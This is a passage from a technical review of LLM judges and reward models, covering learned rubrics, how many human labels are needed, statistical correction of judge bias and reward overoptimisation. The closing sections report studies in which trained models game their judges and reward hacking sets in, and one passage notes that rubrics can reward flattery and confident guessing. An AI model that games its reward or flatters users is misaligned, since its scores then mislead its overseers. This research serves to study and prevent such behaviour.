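With this rubric, the judge Qwen3-8B chose correctly on 80.9% of RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. A reward model of the same size from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues say the rubric used about 370,000 times less data.

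Most of that performance came from pretraining. Without any labels or rubric, the same judge scored 74.4%. Averaged over four test sets, the rubric raised its accuracy from 81.8% to 84.6%, and an earlier method of extracting principles from preferences reached 84.5%. Showing the judge five labelled examples instead of a rubric lowered the average to 79.3%. A developer should therefore measure the judge's accuracy without labels before any fitting.

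The rubrics were also nearly as good when the labels came from GPT-4. For three judges, rubrics learned from human labels scored 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points higher on average. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also suggests that the labels contained little information specific to people and mostly helped the judge apply general standards it shared with GPT-4. Such labels are fine for standards such as accuracy, but for political fairness the developer needs labels that show what particular people think.

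Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, used more labelled pairs, 3,000 in all, to train a model that writes a new rubric for each comparison. A large language model first compared the answers in each pair, quoted the evidence for each difference and wrote a short rubric. The researchers kept a rubric only if it led a judge to the answer labelled as better, then trained a smaller model to write similar ones. In one case, the better answer was a short summary and the worse one was a long report that broke off mid-sentence. A judge without a rubric chose the report. The smaller model's rubric required a complete summary, and with it the judge chose the summary.

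With 3,000 training pairs, these rubrics raised average accuracy across three test sets from 76.4% to 85.8%. The average was 85.6% with 1,000 pairs and 86.0% with 12,000. More labels made little difference, probably because the large model supplied the knowledge in the rubrics and the labels only filtered its output.

Labels can also record facts instead of preferences. For *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) collected 200 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model describe the error in each. During reinforcement learning, a judge rejected any solution that contained an error from the resulting list. The table shows how many of 340 test problems the trained model solved.

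| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5.5% |
| Judge without a rubric | 10.5% |
| Judge with the list of errors | 15.2% |
| Program that compares answers with 1,400 known solutions | 16.1% |

The last two results differ by only about three problems. The same approach would suit the citation criterion. A developer could collect 200 unsupported citations and have a model describe what is wrong with each, for example that the source gives a different year or that the answer applies a result from mice to people.

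### Who supplied the labels in the test sets

High scores on these test sets don't necessarily show that a reward agrees with people. According to descriptions by Xie and colleagues and the Skywork researchers, the datasets in this work get their labels in very different ways:

| Dataset | Basis for the label |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Human preferences |
| PPE Preference | Human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models |
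| UltraFeedback | Scores from GPT-4 |
| RMB | Ratings from GPT-4, with human checks |
| RewardBench | Pairs that researchers built semi-automatically and checked by hand |
| RM-Bench | Small changes that make one answer wrong |
| JudgeBench | Questions with answers that can be verified |

The CDRRM researchers tested their rubrics on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. Xie and colleagues used RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Good results on these benchmarks show that a judge can find errors, which is useful for the citation criterion, but they are much weaker evidence that it can predict people's tastes.

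*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, reports that as few as 100 preference pairs are enough to build a rubric for comparing images. In its tests, GPT-5 matched people's choices between two images 72.4% of the time without a rubric and 76.1% with one. Agreement rose to 88.8% when the rubric writer also received examples that people had selected, with reasons for each preference.

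Much of that last gain came from reducing position bias, the tendency to favour an image because it comes first or second. Swapping the images changed GPT-5's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points without a rubric, by 28.2 with one and by 9.3 with the human examples. The examples came from the same dataset as the test pairs, so GPT-5 may have learned some of that dataset's conventions from them. Still, human input made a large difference here, whereas for Auto-Rubric's text judges it hardly mattered whether people or GPT-4 had supplied the labels.

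### Different raters, different rubrics

Work at OpenAI shows how much a learned rubric can depend on who supplied the preferences. Sodhi and colleagues developed ARGO, a method for turning a reward model into a written rubric. ARGO uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write rubrics, giving a higher reward the more closely a judge using the rubric reproduces the reward model's preferences. The researchers applied it to two reward models for chat, one trained on preferences from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on preferences from experts who knew more about OpenAI's rules for its models.

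The rubric for ordinary users ranked relevance and concrete results, such as code or lists, above accuracy. It described concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and favoured answers that accepted the user's premise and sounded confident. The experts' rubric favoured answers that gave users exactly what they requested, with few extras. It penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. A model trained on the first rubric could learn to flatter users and to guess. The two groups also judged different prompts and answers, so not all of the contrast comes from the raters. Giving both groups the same 200 pairs would separate the two causes.

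Sodhi and colleagues also found that, for ordinary users, rubrics fitted to the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate, while rubrics fitted to the users' own labels were about 64% accurate. The researchers suggest that the reward model had smoothed out noise in the human labels, which is plausible for a model trained on so many judgements.

However, they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model on held-out pairs, and give no separate definition for the rubrics fitted to users' labels. If they measured both kinds of rubric against the reward model, the rubrics fitted to the reward model's labels had an obvious advantage, because the test labels came from the same source. The 12-point gap would then show only that these rubrics had learned to imitate the reward model. Testing both kinds on fresh human labels would show which agrees better with users. This approach also requires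 a reward model already trained on data from many people, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed by a developer who is starting from nothing.

### Extending labels with a model, and the case for more data

The probe extends human labels to new pairs, while the method in *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) gets more training data from each labelled pair. Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge each of 3,000 pairs several times, giving its reasoning, without showing it the label. They then matched every judgement that agreed with the label with every judgement that contradicted it. Two correct judgements and three wrong ones, for example, give six training pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs learns which lines of reasoning lead to the labelled answer. Zhao and colleagues report results comparable to those of reward models trained on much larger datasets. Their method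 adds examples of reasoning but no new information about what people prefer, and a pair that the model always judges correctly yields no training pairs.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* makes a strong case for larger datasets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. People labelled some of them under a strict procedure, which required checking factual claims with a search engine and running the code for programming tasks. Language models labelled others after seeing similar pairs that people had labelled. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels, tested it on the human labels, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. After eight rounds, they used the resulting reward models and further model labelling to filter the remaining pairs without more human work. They kept 26 million pairs in all.

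The best 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on this set averaged 85.8% over seven test sets, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. On PPE Preference, where the labels are human votes, it scored 77.3%, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o as a judge. Its training pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and some may resemble the test pairs. The comparison that favoured Auto-Rubric used a version of Skywork built on a different base model. The version above scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, higher than the 80.9% of the 8-billion-parameter judge with Auto-Rubric's criteria, which weakens that comparison.

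Size alone did not produce these results. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model. In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

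Labels also helped more when annotators had more information and better tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average from 71.0 to 71.4, which is within the variation between the sets of pairs they labelled. When they were also told what the user wanted and how to judge the answers, the average rose to 72.1. With the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools, it reached 74.2. A developer who can afford only 400 labels may therefore gain more by giving annotators the time and tools to check each answer than by collecting twice as many quick judgements.

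## Calculating how many labels it takes to check the judge

Developers usually want a judge to supply a number, such as the share of a model's answers that meet the criterion. Human labels can supply it too. If people label n answers chosen at random and a share b of all the model's answers are good, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(b(1 − b) / n)

With 200 labels and a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error is plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels. The total number of answers in the collection hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

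A judge can score 10,000 more answers for very little money. Those scores can narrow the margin of error, but the developer first has to find out how far the judge's average is from the human average.

### Bias behind a high agreement rate

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, define judge bias as the judge's average minus the true pass rate:

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

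Here p is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and q is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The first term accounts for bad answers that the judge accepts, which raise its average, and the second accounts for good answers that it rejects, which lower the average.

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are good, and the judge is right 90% of the time on good and bad answers alike. It wrongly accepts 2% of all answers and wrongly rejects 8%, so it reports a pass rate of 74%. The bias is −6 points, although the judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers.

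For a model with a true pass rate of 20%, the same judge would report 26%. If p and q are the same for every model, the judge makes models look more alike but ranks them correctly. But p and q can differ between models, and the agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the errors. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can be biased by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 90% agreement, a judge could overrate one model by ten points and underrate another by ten, so its ranking is guaranteed to be correct only for models more than 20 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points, so guaranteeing their ranking would require an agreement rate above 99%.

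A judge can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and developers mark other models against its answers. A model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the judge scores 100. A model that also gets six of the judge's 16 mistakes right is better but scores 94, because those six correct answers are marked wrong. A model that gets ten of them right scores 90. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the questions correctly, but marking the ten best models against its answers changed their order considerably. Llama was one of the ten and received a perfect score because it was marked against its own answers.

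Careful validation can miss the problem. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) had six models score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. On 30 essays per topic, the average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained raters, conventionally considered substantial agreement. Yet the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p ≈ 0.0002), while the raters' scores for all 860 essays did not. The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

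In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scales, such false findings were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a consistent judge produces little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group looks statistically significant.

### Combining the judge's scores with human labels

The true pass rate equals the judge's average plus the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict. A developer can measure the judge's average on thousands of unlabelled answers and estimate the difference on the anchor set. This method is called prediction-powered inference:

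estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the anchor set

A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose the judge passes 74% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On an anchor set of 200, people pass 158 answers and the judge passes 145. The average difference is 13/200, or 6.5 points. Adding this to 74% gives an estimated human pass rate of 80.5%. The human labels alone would have given 79%. The estimate is higher because the judge passed only 72.5% of the anchor set, compared with 74% of the unlabelled answers, which suggests that the anchor answers were slightly worse.

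If the developer draws the anchor set at random, the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. Its variance, the square of its standard error, is

variance = Var(judge's verdict) / N + Var(human label − judge's verdict) / n

where N is the number of unlabelled answers. When N is large, the second term is the one that matters. With a true pass rate of 80% and a judge that is right 90% of the time, the difference is +1 on 8% of answers, −1 on 2%, and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, compared with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the human labels alone. The margin falls from 5.5 points to 4.3, as if people had labelled about 330 answers.

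Giving the judge less weight improves on this:

estimate = human average on the anchor set + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the anchor set)

A weight λ of 1 gives the first method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With many judge scores, the best weight is the covariance of the labels and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. People pass 80% of answers, the judge passes 74%, and 72% pass with both, so the covariance is 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.128. The variance of the verdicts is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924, which makes the best weight about 0.67. In the example, the estimate becomes 79 + 0.67 × 1.5, or 80.0%.

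The gain in precision depends on the squared correlation between labels and verdicts:

ρ² = 0.128² / (0.16 × 0.1924) = 0.53

With unlimited judge scores, n labels then do the work of n / (1 − ρ²). Here, 200 labels do the work of about 430, and the margin falls to 3.8 points. With a limited number of answers, Arawjo gives the formula

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where N now includes the labelled answers. Scoring 10,000 answers makes the 200 labels worth about 420, and scoring only 1,000 makes them worth about 350.

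### The most a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes/no scores, no unbiased method that uses only these labels and verdicts can do better than having 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many labels. Collecting more judge scores brings the developer closer to this limit. The table shows how much different judges help when the true pass rate is 80% and people label 200 answers.

| Judge right on good and bad answers | Judge reports | ρ² | 200 labels do the work of | Margin |
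|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 0.11 | 220 | 5.2 points |
| 80% | 68% | 0.26 | 270 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.53 | 430 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.73 | 750 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.94 | 3,300 | 1.4 |

A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. As in the earlier kappa example, if the true pass rate is 90%, a judge that accepts 90% of answers at random agrees with people on 82% of all answers. This judge has no bias, but its verdicts add no information to the human labels.

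The main theorem shows that if a judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. A judge that accepted every answer would have an agreement rate equal to the model's score, so the theorem covers judges that agree with people no more often than that one would. Such a judge can still be informative. If a model fails on 2% of its answers and the judge flags 4%, including all the real failures, the agreement rate and the model's score are both 98%, but ρ² is 0.49 and the labels count almost double.

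A given judge therefore becomes less useful as models improve. A judge that is right 90% of the time multiplies the effective number of human labels by 2.1 when the model passes 80% of the time, by 1.6 when the model passes 90% of the time, and by 1.3 when it passes 95% of the time.

The theorem assumes yes/no scores and labels drawn uniformly at random. Dorner and colleagues found a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, after the developer recalibrates those probabilities against human labels. In their tests with yes/no verdicts, the possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when much stronger models judged Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far smaller. They also cite earlier studies in which the gain was rarely above 50%.

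The limit of two does not apply when the judge agrees with people more often than the model succeeds. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. The judge in the worked example meets this condition, but its gain is only slightly above two. Dorner and colleagues expect larger gains for tasks where checking is much easier than doing, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

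A judge may save few human labels even on citation checking, which looks like such a task because comparing a sentence with a page is easier than writing a well-sourced report. Suppose 90% of claims are supported, and the judge accepts 82% of those and rejects 86% of the others, rates in the range that Leung and colleagues measured. It would agree with people on only 82% of all claims and mark 75% as supported. Combined with the judge's verdicts, 200 human labels would estimate the supported share about as precisely as 260 human labels alone.

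### Recommended label counts

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a planning rule. The developer works out how many labels the check would take without a judge, then multiplies by 1 − ρ². Without a judge, people would have to label about 500 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change from a known pass rate of 80%. With the judge from the worked example and plenty of judge scores, about 235 labels are enough.

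Comparing two models takes more labels because both pass rates are uncertain. To detect the difference between 80% and 85%, people would have to label about 900 answers from each model, or about 445 from each with the same judge. Running both models on the same prompts lowers these numbers if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) starts from a target precision and looks for combinations of human labels and judge scores that reach it. With a ρ² of 0.7, a developer can match the precision of 200 human labels with 100 labels and 400 judge scores, or with 65 labels and 2,000 judge scores. At least 60 labels are needed, no matter how many judge scores are added.

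| Work | Human labels | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The number without a judge, times 1 − ρ² | Many judge scores |
| Kim | 65 to match the precision of 200 | ρ² of 0.7, 2,000 judge scores |
| Arawjo | At least 30 per model or other condition, never below 15 | ρ² of at least 0.4 |
| Dorner and colleagues | At least half the number without a judge | Agreement rate no higher than the model's score |

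Arawjo sets 30 labels as the minimum for the statistical method to work properly, but that may be far too few for a useful estimate. With 300 judge scores and a ρ² (the squared correlation between judge scores and human labels) of 0.4, 30 labels give an estimate as precise as 47 labels would without the judge. At a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error would still be about 11 percentage points. Arawjo advises against using the judge at all when ρ² is below about 0.2.

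Small samples also need different formulas for the interval. If a judge agrees with people on all 30 answers in a sample, the formula at the start of this section gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson score interval, which Arawjo recommends for shares, runs from 89% to 100%. Arawjo also warns against most bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data many times, because they were usually too narrow with fewer than 100 items.

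Prediction-powered inference also depends on not using the anchor set for tuning. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations of a simple version of the method that uses the same labels for fitting and correction. When a tenth of the items had labels, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 87% of the time.

When labels are very scarce, accepting a little bias can reduce the total error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the anchor set to derive plausible ranges for the judge's error rates, then finds the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest with few labels.

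### Rare failures

Suppose people label 100 answers and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the sample can't rule out a rate of almost 3%. In general, finding no failures in n labels is consistent with a rate of up to about 3/n. Showing that failures occur in fewer than one answer in a thousand takes about 3,000 labels with no failures.

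Even low error rates matter because training uses the judge so often. In a run with as many scores as R1-Zero's 5.3 million, a judge that was wrong on 1% of answers would give 53,000 wrong scores.

A judge with a high agreement rate may miss most rare failures. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), language models checked a benchmark of sentence pairs, about 5.5% of which were flawed. The models agreed with the majority of the human judges on 94% to 95% of the pairs, about as often as a program that approved every pair would have (94.5%), and found only 9% to 20% of the flawed ones. A single human judge agreed with the majority less often, on 87% of the pairs, but found 47% of the flawed ones.

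Measuring the share of failures that the judge catches requires enough labelled failures. If 2% of answers are failures, labelling 400 random answers will yield about eight. If the judge catches six of the eight, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 93%.

Some recent methods oversample failures and then correct for it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model write many partial answers and generate more continuations from those that seem likely to end in a failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 from 1,024 labelled outputs. At a rate of three in 100,000, direct sampling would have about a 3% chance of finding at least one failure in that many outputs. For the larger programs in its tests,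 running the code showed whether an output had failed, but people would take much longer to label 1,024 essays.

### Weighting selected items and checking subgroups

A simpler way to find failures is to label a larger share of the answers the judge flags than of those it passes. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 10,000 answers. People label 150 of those and find 90 real failures. They also label 250 of the 9,700 answers the judge passed and find one failure. That makes 91 failures in 400 answers, or 23%, which is far above the true rate because the sample contains so many flagged answers.

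To correct this, the developer divides each count of failures by the chance that people would label an answer from that group. People labeled half of the flagged answers, so the 90 failures they found there stand for 180. They labeled about one in 39 of the answers that the judge passed, so the single failure they found there stands for about 39. The estimated total is 219 failures in 10,000 answers, or 2.2%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the answers that the judge passed. Even if people had found no failures among the 250 they labeled, there could still be more than 100 among all 9,700.

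Kim applies the same weights to prediction-powered inference. The judge scores every item, and each labelled item contributes a correction:

(human label − judge's score) / chance of selection

The developer adds up the corrections, divides the sum by the total number of items, and adds the result to the judge's average. This estimate is right on average because the developer chose each item's chance of selection and knows it exactly. A sample from active learning can serve the same purpose only if every item had some chance of selection and the program recorded that chance.

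Varying the selection chances can also reduce the number of labels needed when the judge is better at some topics than others. In Kim's example, each of two groups has 500 items, and ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Labelling 94 items, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, gives an overall estimate as precise as 200 human labels alone would. An unsuitable split, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second, takes 195 labels for the same precision. But in the cases Kim tested, the best split needed at most about 13% fewer labels than sampling both groups equally.

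An accurate overall estimate can hide serious errors in subgroups. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. If 200 labels are split equally among eight topics, each topic gets 25, and an 80% pass rate estimated from those 25 labels alone, without the judge's scores, has a margin of error of about 16 points.

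For political fairness, the developer should at least check replies that favour the left separately from replies that favour the right. A judge might be five points too generous to one group and five points too harsh on the other, which could average out to no overall bias. A model trained on its scores would then learn to favour one side. If the judge's errors vary as much as in the worked example, 100 labels per group are enough to measure the difference between the two biases to within about nine points, so a ten-point difference would be barely detectable. Measuring the difference to within five points takes about 300 labels per group.

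### What statistical correction cannot repair

An older correction estimates the judge's two error rates from labelled answers and solves for the true pass rate:

b = (judge's average + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

In the worked example, this formula gives (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.80. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples the formula is less precise than prediction-powered inference with the same labels. But a developer who uses it can measure p and q once and reuse them for other models without new labels.

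Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* how badly this can go wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models. On the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its p + q − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

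| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates shared between the models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for all the models made the result worse, because the formula divides any mismatch by p + q − 1, which was small. Prediction-powered inference found the right winner but greatly overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends measuring p + q − 1 separately for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. The same caution applies to successive versions of one model.

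Collecting more judge scores doesn't help when the judge favours a feature such as elaborate wording. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, consider a common model in which the judge's preference depends on the difference between two answers' apparent quality:

apparent quality = true quality + c × elaboration

Elaboration is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, and c is the judge's bias. If the true quality of every elaborate answer rises by one point and c falls by one point, the judge's choices stay the same. Comparisons between fixed answers therefore can't distinguish a judge biased toward elaboration from a set in which the elaborate answers are better. In tests on 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about the difference.

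Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. The developer can write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so that any preference the judge shows between them must be bias. Or people can label a few answers to show whether a correction makes the judge agree with them more. With at least ten trusted labels, this second test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 simulated decisions. Ten labels are enough to decide whether to apply a particular correction, but far too few to estimate a pass rate.

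### Contested labels and several acceptable ratings

All these formulas assume the human labels are correct. If people disagree about the criterion, the interval can be narrow and still describe the wrong quantity. Suppose every reply in a collection strikes 60% of people as fair, and one randomly chosen person labels each sampled reply. The estimated pass rate will be close to 60%, and more labels will make it more precise. But the share of replies that a majority considers fair is 100%. A panel drawn from one political side might give another figure, also with a narrow margin. The developer has to decide which of these quantities to measure, as in the pilot on fairness.

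Even one person may find more than one rating reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that forcing a choice can then make the check on the judge misleading. Suppose people would accept either "fair" or "unfair" as a label for a reply, but choose "fair" when they have to pick one. A judge that also accepts both labels but picks "unfair" will count as wrong, while a judge that accepts only "fair" will count as right, although its view differs from theirs.

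Guerdan and colleagues tested five judges on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. One of the original labelling options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so some people who chose it might also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried several values for this unknown number of people, then compared how often each judge would agree with the human raters on whether to allow or remove a comment.

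| Assumed share who would also have accepted "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Choosing the judge with the highest agreement rate would select Sonnet in every row. If the true share were 30%, Sonnet's decisions would match people's about a third less often than Mistral Small's. The table shows that the original labels weren't enough to determine which judge was better. The table can't determine this either, because the share is an assumption.

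The remedy is to let raters mark every rating they consider reasonable, or to add an option such as "either". In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. With a single forced choice per item, the decision to allow or remove an item differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of the items. When checking political fairness, a developer who can collect 600 ratings may therefore learn more from three ratings on each of 200 replies than from one rating on each of 600.

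## Relabelling as the trained model and the criteria change

Suppose a judge agrees with human labels of political fairness on 90% of 200 replies. The model wrote those replies before training, and people labelled them by the standards they held then. Training changes the replies, and standards change as raters see more examples or developers rewrite the rules. After either change, the 90% figure may no longer hold, however carefully people chose the original labels.

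### Rare errors become common

Suppose people would reject 2% of a model's outputs because of a flaw, but the judge gives those outputs its top score. If people label 100 random outputs before training, they have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of missing the flaw entirely. If they find one or two cases, the judge will still look about 98% accurate.

If 2% of a model's answers have a flaw that the judge mistakenly gives the top score, the judge is wrong about 2% of ordinary outputs. When the model writes 64 answers to each prompt and only the highest-scoring one is kept, the judge is wrong about 73% of the selected answers, because that is the chance that at least one of the 64 has the flaw (1 − 0.98⁶⁴).

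Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection at every step. With 16 answers per question, as in R1-Zero's training, 28% of questions would have at least one flawed answer. If one answer gets the top score and the other 15 share a lower one, the top answer's score after centring and scaling is +3.9, so training makes that answer much more probable. Suppose the odds of a flawed answer start at 1 to 49 and rise by 5% with each step. After 80 steps, half of all answers have the flaw, and the unchanged judge's accuracy has dropped from 98% to 50%.

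Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and their scores were the only reward. Wang calibrated each judge on 4,000 answers from before training, setting its threshold to accept 80% of the correct ones. The table shows the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of held-out problems at the start.

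| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |

The wrong answers had become more convincing. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one in which a larger model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training tended to remain more reliable, but even the best one came to accept about three times as many wrong answers.

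In a control run, Wang rewarded correct final answers instead. The larger model's accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the judges caused its failure to improve in the runs that used them. The smaller model made no measurable progress even with correct rewards, so for that model only the losses in the table can be attributed to the judges. The judges' rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 30% within an average of 13 to 49 steps, depending on the judge and the model, so a developer who waited until step 100 to collect new labels would have been too late.

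### How much optimisation the labels support

The standard account of this problem comes from OpenAI, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people because human labels would have cost too much. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them, optimised against the smaller models, and had the large one score the results. Its score first rose and then fell. When the optimisation consisted of picking the best of n answers, the true score followed the formula

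true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the original model's. α describes the early gain, and β describes the damage that builds up later. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

More labels gave better final scores and less damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, and larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons. That threshold applies to fine-tuning an entire GPT-3-style model. The probes and rubrics described earlier got useful results from 500 labels or fewer, but Gao and colleagues did not test how well probes and rubrics hold up under optimisation.

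Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. In their model, the greatest possible improvement in the true score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Optimisation helps until K is about as large as log M. After that, only more labels can raise the limit, and further optimisation risks making the outputs worse.

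The logarithm appears because labels only help to pick good outputs from those they cover, and picking from a larger set has diminishing returns. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9. If we ignore the constants, log M is 6.0 for 400 labels, 6.7 for 800 and 12.6 for 300,000. Doubling a small set of labels therefore lets a developer optimise only slightly further.

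Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable score, and about 95% to 96% after they made a third of the labels wrong. A version without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fitted far worse. They selected among finished answers and did not train a model by reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that nobody uses information about quality to choose which outputs get labels, so it does not cover labels that people add during training to the outputs that currently score highest.

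In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that those outputs matter most. They rank the original model's outputs from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest, and show that training gives an output of rank u a weight proportional to e^(u/β), where a smaller β means more optimisation. (This is not the β in Gao and colleagues' formula.) With β = 0.1, the top tenth of outputs carries 63% of the weight. This is only moderate optimisation, with about the same KL divergence as picking the best of nine answers. In their calculations, a reward that put the best outputs in the wrong order looked acceptable at first but then failed badly. A reward that ranked the top 10% correctly and misgraded the rest came close to the best possible result at moderate divergence.

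### Rubrics and stronger judges

A rubric makes the criteria explicit, but the model can still learn to exploit mistakes in how the judge applies them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with automatically generated rubrics. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria. Of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly counted as met during training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end.

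The model's quality on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost 25% of that gain. A model trained with a stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of medical criteria, was still improving at the last checkpoint.

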